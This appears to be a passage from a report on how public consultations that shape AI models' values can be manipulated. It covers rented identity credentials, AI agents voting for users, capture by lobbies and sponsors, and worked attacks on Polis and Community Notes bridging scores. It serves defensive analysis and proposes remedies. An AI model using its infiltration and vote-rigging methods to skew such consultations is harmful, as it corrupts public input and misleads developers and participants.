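A credential stops one person from inventing a thousand others, but not from paying a thousand others to lend him theirs. In the earlier example, 1,001 extra votes reversed a 55–45 result among 10,000 voters. If each credential rents for $20, the attack costs

1,001 × $20 = $20,020

The $20 figure is illustrative. The broadband industry's campaign paid about 49 cents for each fake comment on net neutrality, and at that price 1,001 votes would cost about $490. Verification would therefore make this attack roughly 40 times as expensive, though still possible. The industry's 8.5 million comments would have cost $170 million instead of $4.2 million.

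Whether the price is high enough to deter an attack depends on how much the attacker could gain. Suppose a company would make $1 million if a developer adopted a certain principle. If winning the vote gives the principle a one in ten chance of adoption, the win is worth $100,000 on average, and the attack is profitable. If the chance is one in 75, which is the share of public principles that Anthropic reported adding to its constitution in 2024, the win is worth about $13,300, and the attack loses money.

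Small consultations are much cheaper to attack. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, reversing a 55–45 split on a typical statement would take 14 extra votes, which would cost $280. If the attacker had to rent a hundred credentials to get 14 votes on that statement, the cost would be about $2,000.

It is hard to know what people would really charge. Biometric Update quotes Matt Moynahan, who runs another security company and is critical of World, describing a typical user as a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. If $40 is enough to persuade someone to have their eyes scanned, $20 for one vote about a chatbot seems plausible. The credential's privacy may lower the price further. Nobody can link its uses, so lending it for one consultation has no consequences for the holder on other websites.

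Renting has a drawback for the attacker that fake accounts don't, because any lender could report him. If each of 1,001 lenders has a one in a thousand chance of telling the organisers, the chance that at least one will is about 63 per cent. Organisers could raise that chance by offering a reward. They could also let holders change their votes until the last day, so that a buyer could never be sure of keeping the votes he had paid for.

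### Exclusion, surveillance, coercion and issuers

The World Bank counts 800 million people without a legal identity, about one in ten worldwide, and 2.9 billion without access to a digital ID. A consultation that required either would exclude them, and their views on what an AI system should do for people without papers may well differ from everyone else's. Advocates of biometrics reply that nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, though the scanners may be less accurate for some groups than others. Accepting several kinds of proof would exclude fewer people, but it would again let one person use several credentials. Organisers cannot engineer this conflict away, so they have to decide how many duplicate votes to tolerate to avoid losing a legitimate one.

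Verification may also frighten people into silence. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes proof of humanity as a balance between privacy, free speech and authenticity. A zero-knowledge proof in theory protects all three, but few participants can check the mathematics, and people who believe the government can trace their votes will act as if it can. A dishonest website could also tell participants that their credentials need renewing and ask for photographs of their passports. Adler and colleagues answer that, without credentials, institutions overrun by false accounts may demand everyone's legal name, which would be worse. That is a good argument when the totals matter, but organisers who only want to collect reasons, as US agencies mostly do with public comments, can ignore the totals and do without verification.

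Credentials are also vulnerable to people who have power over their holders. An employer can tell staff to hand over their phones, or a husband can vote with his wife's phone. Requiring a face scan at each use makes a credential harder to lend than requiring a PIN, which works for anyone who knows it. But Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator's biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* describes a Spanish ruling that, as a trade association for age-checking companies interprets it, forbids making a biometric the only way to use a digital identity. The association has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it is right about the weakness of PINs. Even with a face scan, a wife who is present when the vote is cast may still be acting under pressure from her husband.

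The issuer is perhaps the most serious weakness. It could easily add 1,001 invented keys to its list, and the privacy that protects honest holders would stop the organisers from telling which keys were real. An issuer could also refuse credentials to its opponents, as a hostile government might with dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. An auditor could at least compare the number of keys with the number of people who enrolled, though a dishonest issuer might invent enrolments to match.

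Conflicts of interest can arise without any fraud. Altman leads OpenAI and co-founded the company behind World ID. If OpenAI accepted World ID when consulting the public about its models, that company would decide who counted as a member of the public. *Personhood credentials* had several authors who worked at OpenAI, including two of its three lead authors, though the paper says it endorses no particular system.

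### When an AI agent speaks for a person

All of this assumes that the verified person takes part herself. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It periodically checks for new deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. In each one it writes an opinion for her, may propose a statement that the whole group could accept, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and can still find a winner when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

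Users can also connect agents they run themselves, so one person could in principle send many. If someone added 20 agents to a deliberation that had 54, they would control 27 per cent of the rankings. A platform could prevent this by requiring each agent to present a proof based on its owner's credential. All 20 would produce the same nullifier, so the platform could refuse 19 of them or give each a twentieth of a vote. It would also need to limit how many statements each person can propose, or someone could flood the list with their own. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to credentials in this way, and in March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, a tool that lets agents show they act for a verified human.

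The platform would also have to establish that the owner had authorised the agent to speak on this subject and had not changed her mind. A signed permission with an expiry date could do that. No credential can show that the agent says what she thinks, and evidence from Habermolt gives reason to doubt that it does. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions written this way had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user on the topic, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own leanings influenced the opinions. If so, the votes of 54 verified people could largely reflect one model.

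The similarity also makes false agents harder to spot, because the genuine ones already resemble each other. A platform also cannot rely on owners to notice a problem. Of 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, even though the platform emailed them an action to review every week. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an owner who never checks her agent would not notice if someone else had taken it over.

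Agents could make brigading easier too. A lobby could offer its supporters a free agent with the lobby's positions in its notes. If each supporter had a valid credential and agreed, the platform would count every agent, and the lobby would no longer have to remind them to vote.

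## Capture by organised interests and by the sponsor

Capture is lasting control of a process, or of its rules, by an organised interest whose aims differ from those of the people the process should serve. For example, a lobby could capture a process by filling the moderators' posts with its own people. It could then keep winning votes without rallying its supporters each time, as it would have to if it relied on giving them AI agents.

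*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) cites work on the former Soviet states that makes a similar distinction, between corruption and state capture. A firm engages in corruption when it gets an official to apply an existing policy in its favour, and in state capture when it shapes the "basic rules of the game".

In a consultation about AI, a brigade might bring in enough people to vote down a principle. A group that has captured the process could instead have the moderators class the principle as irrelevant, so that nobody votes on it. Every participant could still be a real person voting sincerely, and the published totals would be accurate. Capture is also hard to prove from results, because a principle that suits an industry may have won on its merits. Stronger evidence would be the same group keeping control over several rounds and using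 its position to keep critics out.

### Olson and Stigler on who organises

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often beats a larger one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a developer asks the public whether its assistant should warn people about gambling losses when they ask for betting tips. The warnings would cost four betting firms $2 million a year each and save 10 million users $2 each, so the users have $20 million at stake and the firms $8 million. But a person has a financial reason to contribute only if

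p × v > c

where v is what she gains if her side wins, p is how much her contribution raises its chance of winning, and c is what contributing costs her. If a $500,000 campaign would raise the firms' chance by 30 percentage points, it is worth $600,000 to each firm, so any one of them could profitably pay for all of it. Even if a user's vote had a one in a hundred chance of deciding the matter, it would be worth two cents to her. She would also get the warnings if other users did the work.

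George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because the state can keep out their competitors and politicians need the votes and money an industry can supply. One of his examples was the US airline regulator, which had not let any new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938. But Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most of the large ones, which counts against a simple version of the theory.

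The motive Stigler described, using regulation to hold back competitors, is weak while a consultation binds only the company that runs it, because a developer gains little by imposing a costly principle on itself alone. If a government made the result binding on every developer, a large one might support principles that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Companies in other industries, such as betting firms, already have a motive to influence the consultation.

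Olson's argument needs more adjustment, because many people care about an AI system's values for moral reasons. (He thought his theory less helpful for religious and charitable groups.) Political scientists who study voting often add a term, d, for the satisfaction of taking part, so the condition becomes

p × v + d > c

People who think a chatbot's answers about abortion are a matter of life and death may take part even if they are very unlikely to change the result, while people who would mildly prefer a balanced answer probably won't. Moral stakes therefore let large groups organise without money, but they favour the people with the strongest convictions, who may hold views that most others reject.

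### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of unpaid volunteer administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and gave it a far-right slant. Financial stakes do not easily explain this takeover. The group was able to use the edition's own powers because each language edition governs itself. Administrators can block users, "bureaucrats" can appoint administrators, and "checkusers" can see technical data that helps to identify people with several accounts. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article on Jasenovac, a camp run by Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp", while other editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

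Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 Wikipedians to find out how this happened. Most of the founding editors had left between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one of their successors was almost the only active bureaucrat, and newcomers could gain powers only through personal ties to his circle. A second leader set up private channels on Discord and Telegram and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data. Members of the group agreed on their positions in private and then presented them as the community's view.

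They kept control partly by invoking rules against their critics. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias. Others repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects over points of language or style. The edition had no written procedure for removing an administrator and no policy on when to block people. Many editors gave up, leaving fewer to oppose the group. The group also used false accounts to rig elections for administrators. It had chosen the checkusers, so it controlled the edition's main defence against Sybil attacks.

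The Serbian edition had the same software, a closely related language, nationalist disputes of its own and about as many readers. But early on, one of its founders made anyone who stayed active for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This spread power among many people, and one editor recalled an even split between liberals and right-wingers. The Serbian editors also wrote rules for voting to remove administrators, and only people who had edited recently and had had an account for at least three months could vote. A local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, drew outside attention to the project.

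Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was a valuable target, closed its leadership to newcomers early on and relied on personal ties instead of formal rules. This is plausible, but a comparison of two editions can't establish it. The interviewees mostly saw capture as a threat, and two former administrators said to have played key roles did not reply. The Serbian edition also had more active editors, an average of 318 a month since 2016 compared with 181 for the Croatian edition. The lack of rules may have been partly a result of the capture, because administrators whom nobody could remove had little reason to write a removal procedure. The Serbian edition's practice of giving powers to anyone after a month was also risky, and probably worked because well-meaning volunteers arrived before an organised group did. A consultation about a famous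 chatbot would be a valuable target from its first day.

Editors had complained since about 2007. The wider Wikimedia community finally banned the group's leader from all its projects in November 2020, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, then commissioned a report from an outside expert, who called the case "project capture". He traced it partly to the 2003 decision to create separate national editions alongside the shared Serbo-Croatian one, which left each new edition with a less diverse group of editors. Kharazian and colleagues call this explanation incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions came from the same split. The expert also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. He recommended choosing administrators jointly with the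 neighbouring editions and exploring a full merger.

The Croatian case is more relevant to permanent bodies, such as a standing public council that revises a model's constitution, than to consultations that last a few weeks, in which nobody can hold a post for ten years.

### Capture through wording

A group can also gain lasting influence by getting its language into the text a developer trains its model on. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that plain-text principles invite lobbying because nothing limits what they can contain. Participants can add political slogans or tell a model to be "based", internet slang for stating unpopular opinions without apology.

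A group trying to capture the process can also benefit from vague principles, because somebody has to interpret them later. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. A group that expects to lose a vote on a specific rule might therefore propose a vague one that nearly everyone supports. It could then try to influence the staff who interpret that rule when they choose training examples, with far fewer people watching.

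*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes recording values in a more structured form. In one method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may begin with "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The interviewer then asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and the participant might say whether it is kind or supportive. These criteria count as values only if they are more than a means to something else.

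This should filter out many slogans, but it gives power to whoever designs the interview. A participant who sincerely believes that abortion is wrong may feel that "kind" and "supportive" leave out what matters most to her. Someone who captured the process and controlled what counts as a value could exclude an opponent's view before anyone voted on it. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes structured approaches of this kind as still mostly theoretical.

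A group can make a clear text vague by disputing enough of it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) considers this danger in its plan for a constitution that the public would help maintain for a national AI model, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee would decide the outcome and mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include a minority version with the same standing as the main one, so opponents could challenge everything until nobody knew what the model should do. To prevent this, a challenger would have to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable part of the population and concerns values rather than facts.

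Beltoft and colleagues tested the plan in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens chosen by lot. Some attackers proposed harmful provisions, and others challenged every provision they reviewed. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. Against harmful proposals, at least 95 per cent of runs passed until more than 55 per cent of citizens were hostile. Against mass challenges, the limit was 80 per cent hostile citizens.

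The challenges did their damage mainly by overloading the committee. Averaged over all levels of hostility, the committee adopted 40 per cent of the harmless proposals when attackers filed challenges, compared with 67 per cent when they made harmful proposals instead. It could handle only 20 items a round, and citizens already made 20 new proposals a round, so any challenge lengthened the queue. Even with no attackers, 465 items were still waiting at the end. A committee with more time might withstand mass challenges much better.

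The apparent resistance to harmful proposals depends heavily on the assumption that no developer is hostile. In the simulation, a hostile member votes for a harmful proposal 95 per cent of the time and an honest one does so by mistake 15 per cent of the time. If h of the 50 members are hostile, the expected number of votes for it is

0.95h + 0.15(50 − h) = 7.5 + 0.8h

A harmful proposal needs 25 votes, which it gets on average once 22 members are hostile. If the developers, who hold 25 seats, were all honest, attackers would need 22 of the 25 citizen seats. But if the developers were hostile and every citizen honest, the proposal would get 27.5 votes on average and would usually pass. Beltoft and colleagues found that giving developers three-quarters of the seats almost eliminated the danger from citizens, but this reduced citizens' power and would give a hostile developer complete control.

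### The sponsor as a possible captor

The sponsor, the organisation that commissions a process, starts with much of the control that an outside group would have to win. The organisers of Anthropic's 2023 exercise had ordinary reasons for their choices, but a self-interested sponsor could have used the same control to steer the result.

| Choice | What the organisers did, and why | How a sponsor could abuse it |
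|---|---|---|
| Question | Asked for rules for a chatbot's behaviour, to produce a constitution | Keep decisions about building or selling it off the agenda |
| Sample | Screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after poor data in pilots | Screen out likely critics |
| Example statements | Supplied 21, to show what a usable statement looked like | Put its favourite ideas first |
| Moderation | Removed demands that the training method could not meet | Call an unwelcome demand infeasible |
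| Cut-off | Matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, to reduce the risk of failed training | Pick the cut-off after seeing what would pass |
| Rewording | Turned statements into instructions, with few changes | Weaken a demand while editing it |

There is no evidence that Anthropic abused any of these powers. Huang and colleagues openly call the choices subjective. Two people separately counted the distinct ideas, three separately merged similar statements, and each group settled its differences by consensus. The researchers thought the example statements probably had little effect on the result, because participants soon had many others to vote on. They did not test this, and the examples could also have influenced what people wrote. The cut-off probably mattered more, because it fell close to the median score and a slightly different choice could have added or removed a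 number of principles.

The question put to participants may have limited the public's influence most. They could ask for a fairer chatbot, but the exercise gave them no way to delay its release or change how Anthropic was run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such decisions. Even in training, the public's principles governed only part of the model's behaviour, because both experimental models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings.

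The sponsor also decides what to adopt. If it compares each public principle with its existing policy and keeps whichever it prefers, no vote can leave it with a policy it considers worse. The public may still gain where the sponsor agrees or doesn't mind, and the accessibility principle that Anthropic adopted could be an example, but the public cannot make the sponsor accept anything it dislikes.

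### Participation-washing and "contribution is capture"

Participation-washing means consulting people to make a decision look democratic without letting their answers affect it. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation to distinguish degrees of influence. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, they listen but don't have to act. At the top, citizens share or hold power. A consultation in the middle can still be useful if its organisers are honest about how little it binds them.

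The Odyssean Institute argues that OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme looked more like market research than shared government, because the teams could only advise and had no influence over release decisions. It also criticises the 2023 exercise for giving participants too little background, citing vague statements such as "AI should be more convenient". The institute promotes its own method of public deliberation, so it has an interest in finding fault with other methods. But its point about power doesn't depend on its motives, since OpenAI did not commit to following the teams' advice.

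A more radical criticism applies even when a company follows the public's answers faithfully. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao argue that "contribution is capture". They were writing about sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people rate responses, but much of the argument applies to consultations about values. Participants give a company their time and knowledge, which make its product more valuable, and the company alone decides how to use it.

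Suppose warehouse workers tell a developer how a considerate supervisor should speak. The developer trains a model on their answers and sells it to their employer, who uses it to monitor them in that considerate tone. The workers may be worse off, even though they answered sincerely and the developer did what they asked. Better participation could increase the harm, because long discussions take more unpaid work and a more representative sample makes the model effective on more people. According to sarin and Bao, the arrangement becomes less exploitative only as contributors gain real power over development and deployment.

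Paying participants would answer the complaint about free labour but not the one about control. But participants are often users too, and a disabled person may benefit from a more accessible model even if she has no say in who else buys it. And if every contribution to a product that someone else controls counts as capture, the word no longer distinguishes an honest consultation from a rigged one. The warehouse example is still a serious objection to consulting people only about how a model behaves, because the workers' main concern might be whether their employer should have the model at all.

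### The developers' case for discretion

Developers have good reasons not to promise to adopt whatever the public decides. Some proposals are hateful or dangerous, and a company may be legally responsible for what its model does, while participants are not. Training can have unforeseen effects, like the needless apologies of Anthropic's early models, and someone has to correct them quickly. A binding result would also be more valuable to attackers.

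Even sensible people voting honestly can produce instructions that no model could follow. Suppose three people vote on three statements.

| Participant | The AI should answer every lawful question | The AI should never explain how weapons work | Some questions about how weapons work are lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

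The majority's answers contradict each other even though each person's answers are consistent, which social choice theorists call the discursive dilemma. Somebody must decide which statement to give up, because the votes don't settle it. In the 2023 exercise, the researchers left conflicts between principles to the model, and Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs will need much more human input.

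These arguments justify letting a developer refuse a principle for a stated reason. They give weaker support for letting it rewrite the principle, because participants can see a refusal but may mistake a weakened principle for a success. A developer can also use safety as an excuse. If the public wanted an assistant to mention cheaper rival products, the developer might call the principle unsafe when it would only cost the company money. Participants can't judge that claim unless the developer explains the danger.

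### Remedies and their limits

Organisers can publish their rules before the vote and the anonymised data afterwards. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, so outsiders can try a different cut-off and see which principles change. Publication reveals less about the choice of questions, because the data contain no votes on questions that were left out. It also achieves little if critics have no power to act. Anyone could inspect the edits on Croatian Wikipedia, yet about 13 years passed between the early complaints and the ban.

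Beltoft and colleagues also propose keeping a record of the positions that lost. If one part of the population loses in every round, an auditor can investigate whether someone has captured the process. Repeated losses don't prove capture, since a view may just be unpopular, but an auditor could miss the pattern without the record.

Independent organisers could control the question, moderation and wording instead of the sponsor. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project shared this work with Anthropic, so the exercise was not fully independent of its sponsor. Even an outside organiser that hopes for another contract may avoid upsetting the company that pays it. Funding from several companies or a public body, or a fee fixed in advance, would reduce that pressure.

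A sponsor that wants to keep its discretion could promise in advance to adopt every principle that passes or explain why not. In 2023 this would have meant 75 answers, though many could have been short because about half the concepts were already in Anthropic's constitution. The promise would make participation-washing more awkward, but a company could still give poor reasons or break its word unless a contract or law prevented it. Beltoft and colleagues admit that participation-washing is hard to prevent through design, and can only urge developers to take the public's contributions seriously.

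Organisers, moderators and expert advisers should disclose who pays them. This would help most against hidden sponsors, such as the broadband companies that funded the campaign against net neutrality rules. It would help less when a developer consults the public about its own product, because the developer's interest is already obvious.

Rotation shortens capture but doesn't make it rarer. Suppose organisers draw a committee of 50 by lot from 1,000 citizens, 300 of them hostile. The chance of drawing at least 22 hostile members, enough on average to pass a harmful proposal in the simulation, is about 2 per cent. If one committee sits for ten years, that is the chance that all ten years will be bad. With a new draw every year, the chance of at least one bad year is about 20 per cent, but the next committee can probably undo the damage unless the changes are permanent. In the simulation, a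 fifth of settled provisions become core provisions that nobody can challenge again. Frequent rotation also gives more influence to permanent staff, who know the process better than each new committee.

Finally, participants need someone outside the process who can overrule the people running it. Croatian editors appealed to the wider Wikimedia community for years before it acted, and the Foundation's report criticised that route for failing to resolve the problem. Smallbones quotes the Foundation's head of trust and safety as saying that the Foundation "did not adequately understand" some of the risks. But the ban was possible because the wider community had powers that the local administrators did not control. Consultations about AI seem to have no similar body. An appeals panel whose members the sponsor did not choose could restore a deleted statement or order a new count. Captors would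 have reason to target the panel too, but they would then have to control two bodies.

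## Aggregation that rewards agreement across opposed groups

An appeals panel can order a recount, but that changes nothing when a campaign has brought in real supporters who each voted once. Organisers can guard against such a campaign by using bridging-based aggregation, which scores an item by its support across groups that usually disagree instead of by its total support. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using the idea with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and calls the usual version "diverse approval".

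Bridging should resist a one-sided crowd because a campaign mostly recruits people who already agree with it. Those people will tend to vote alike on other matters too, so the software will put them in the same group. Most of that group already supports the campaign's item, so extra votes from it add little to the item's score. To raise the score much, the campaign needs votes from people who normally take the other side, which it can get by persuading those people or impersonating them.

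### How Polis scores agreement

Polis, the platform Anthropic used in 2023, sorts participants into opinion groups according to their votes. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplies the estimates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate for one group as

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they have little effect once many people have. The examples below omit them.

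Suppose group A has 600 voters and group B has 400. A disputed statement has the support of 80 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. Then 400 attackers arrive and all vote for it. A second statement has 80 per cent support in both groups until 400 opponents arrive.

| Situation | Support in A | Support in B | Total support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed statement | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.24 |
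| 400 supporters join A | 88% | 30% | 71% | 0.26 |
| 400 supporters join B | 80% | 65% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Popular statement | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 400 opponents join B | 80% | 40% | 57% | 0.32 |

If the 400 supporters vote like members of A on everything else, they raise total support by 11 percentage points but barely affect the bridging score. If they first vote like members of B, so that Polis places them in B, the bridging score more than doubles. Bridging therefore works well against an influx of supporters only when they don't disguise which group they belong to.

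Blocking a statement is also easy. Adding k opponents to a group of n voters multiplies the statement's score by n / (n + k), so the score halves when k equals n, whatever the size of the other groups. If B had only 50 members and A had 950, adding 50 opponents to B would cut the popular statement's score from 0.64 to 0.32, while total support would fall only from 80 to 76 per cent. The Computational Democracy Project says one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring well even if every other group supports it unanimously. Polis's makers intended small groups to have this power, but the rule also gives it to anyone who can get into one.

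In Anthropic's exercise, a statement needed a score of 0.723 to be included, which meant about 85 per cent agreement in each group if both supported it equally. If 70 of a statement's 139 votes came from one group, 20 opponents in that group would have kept it out even if the other 119 voters had all agreed with it.

### Why infiltrators look like bridge-builders

Infiltrators vote with group B on most statements and then break with it on the one they care about. A sincere member of B who agrees with A on that subject votes the same way, and bridging rules are designed to reward votes like hers. If organisers removed everyone in B who sided with A on a statement, they would remove her along with the infiltrators. They would need other evidence, such as 400 members of B voting with A on the same statement within an hour, but a real change of opinion after a news story could look similar.

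To infiltrate group B, attackers have to vote for its favourite statements, which may then become principles too. A company that wants one clause about its own industry will hardly care, but a political movement might dislike helping its opponents get their other statements adopted.

Attackers also need to know how members of B vote. Polis can show participants a live map on which they click a group to see the statements that distinguish it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe this map as optional in *Polis*, so organisers could hide it until voting closes. Hiding it would remove a feature that the platform's makers hoped would help people reach agreement by showing them common ground. It also wouldn't stop attackers who already know the subject's politics well enough to imitate the other side.

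One person might be able to play all the infiltrators, because bridging doesn't distinguish one person with 400 accounts from 400 people. *What we think about Polis*, a blog post from another civic platform, says that someone can create several identities on Polis by using different devices or disguising their connection. The post is weak evidence because it comes from a competitor, and organisers can add identity checks.

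### Could attackers create a group of their own?

According to Small and colleagues, Polis forms its groups in five steps.

1. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It fills each gap in the remaining voting records with the average vote on that statement.
3. It places the participants on its map of opinion, near others who vote alike.
4. It tries dividing them into two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that best combines closeness within groups with distance between them.
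5. It changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best four times in a row.

The last step keeps the display from flickering while votes come in. It would delay a determined bloc only briefly.

Small and colleagues do not discuss attackers who try to form a new group, but the method seems to allow it. Attackers who agreed in advance how to vote on every statement would probably sit close together on the map. If their votes also differed from everyone else's, the software might treat them as a group. If 100 attackers became a third group and all opposed the popular statement, its score would fall from 0.64 to nearly zero, although 73 per cent of all voters would still support it.

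Attackers could also raise a disputed statement's score by forming a new group. If 400 attackers were so unusual that the software's main division separated them from everyone else, A and B would merge into one group with 60 per cent support. The attackers' support would be 100 per cent, giving a score of 0.60. That is higher than they could reach by infiltrating B, and they wouldn't need to imitate anyone.

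Whether either attack would work depends on how many attackers there are, how unusual their votes are and which statements Polis shows them. Polis might place a small bloc inside a larger group. Researchers could test this by adding invented voters to published Polis data, much as others have done with LMArena's votes.

The choice of how to detect groups also gives power to whoever runs the consultation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one right way, and that organisers could even define groups by answers to a few hand-picked statements. Organisers should therefore fix the method, like the other rules, before any votes come in.

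### Other ways to score the same votes

The grouping can affect the result a great deal even without an attack. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied its own version of Polis's method to votes that researchers had collected during the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 people could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist, was approved by 47 per cent, and his supporters were spread evenly along the voters' main line of disagreement. Polis's score ranked him 11th and Arlette Laguiller first, although fewer people approved of her and her supporters were less varied.

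Blair and colleagues also hid some of the votes, because participants in a Polis consultation see only some of the statements. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes were visible. About 15 per cent are visible in typical Polis data, close to the one in seven in Anthropic's exercise. The test probably exaggerates the problem, though. With 12 candidates and 15 per cent of votes visible, fewer than one voter in a thousand would have the seven votes that Polis requires, so there would have been almost no voters to sort. In Anthropic's exercise, one in seven meant more than 30 votes per person.

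Their alternative does without a fixed set of groups. It takes each statement in turn, divides the voters into those who agree with it and those who don't, and measures how well the item under consideration does on both sides. The final score is the average over all these divisions. One version, called pairwise disagreement, scores a single division as

4 × a₁ × a₂ × w × (1 − w)

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's support on the two sides, and w is the share of voters on the first side. Averaged over all the statements, this measures how much pairs of the item's supporters disagree with each other about everything else.

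Another option is to use the lowest support in any group, as the platform Remesh does. Applying all three formulas to the single division between A and B shows how the attacks above would affect each one.

| Situation | Product (Polis) | Lowest support | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed statement | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 400 supporters join A | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 400 supporters join B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
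| Popular statement | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 400 opponents join B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The alternatives resist a one-sided crowd even better than Polis does. Under pairwise disagreement, the supporters who join A slightly lower the score because they make a typical pair of supporters less likely to disagree. But infiltration roughly doubles the disputed statement's score under all three, and the opponents cut the popular statement's score by about half. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not separate strategic voting from real disagreement.

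Averaging over many divisions makes it harder to gain by manipulating one of them. It may also let people manipulate the result by writing statements, because every statement counts as a division. Someone who submitted twenty versions of the same statement could give that division twenty times the weight, unless moderators removed the copies.

Remesh usually avoids the grouping problem by fixing the groups beforehand, for example as Israelis and Palestinians. An infiltrator then has to lie about his identity, which organisers can sometimes check, whereas they can't check whether someone is imitating other people's votes. Fixed groups suit a conflict with two known sides, but they are harder to choose for an AI system's values, because perhaps nobody knows in advance which differences matter.

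### The Community Notes model

Researchers have studied attacks on bridging most closely in Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, because its code and ratings are public. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if contributors with different viewpoints rate it helpful. The notes are mostly about facts, but a developer could use the formula that scores them to combine ratings of principles or chatbot responses.

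The system doesn't sort people into groups. It gives every rater and every note a position on a scale of viewpoints, and models the rating that rater u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, after allowing for everything else.
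- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, which may be positive or negative.
- f_n is the note's slant on the same scale.

The product f_u × f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they lean opposite ways, which lowers it. The system has no labels for who is on the left or right. It estimates every value from the ratings alone, choosing the numbers that fit them best, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on slant, so the model attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where it can and only the remainder to the note's helpfulness.

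The basic rule publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5. Fitting the model to a single note, with the penalties applied to each rating and the raters' leniency and viewpoints held fixed, gives these results.

| Ratings | Helpfulness | Slant | Published? |
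|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |
| Only one side rates, and says "helpful" | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.29 | 0.89 | No |

Together, the two thresholds stop a one-sided group of raters from getting a note passed. In the second case, adding a thousand raters with the same viewpoint and opinion would leave both numbers unchanged. If the raters' viewpoint were a milder 0.3, the helpfulness would be 0.52, which is enough to pass, but the slant would be 0.78, so the note would still fail.

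### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on invented ratings so that they would know which notes deserved publication. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, or about 92 per note, spread across notes and raters in the same pattern as on X.

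Hostile raters in the simulation rated helpful notes as unhelpful and rated everything else honestly. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. The hostile raters did not need to plan together or contact each other to cause this.

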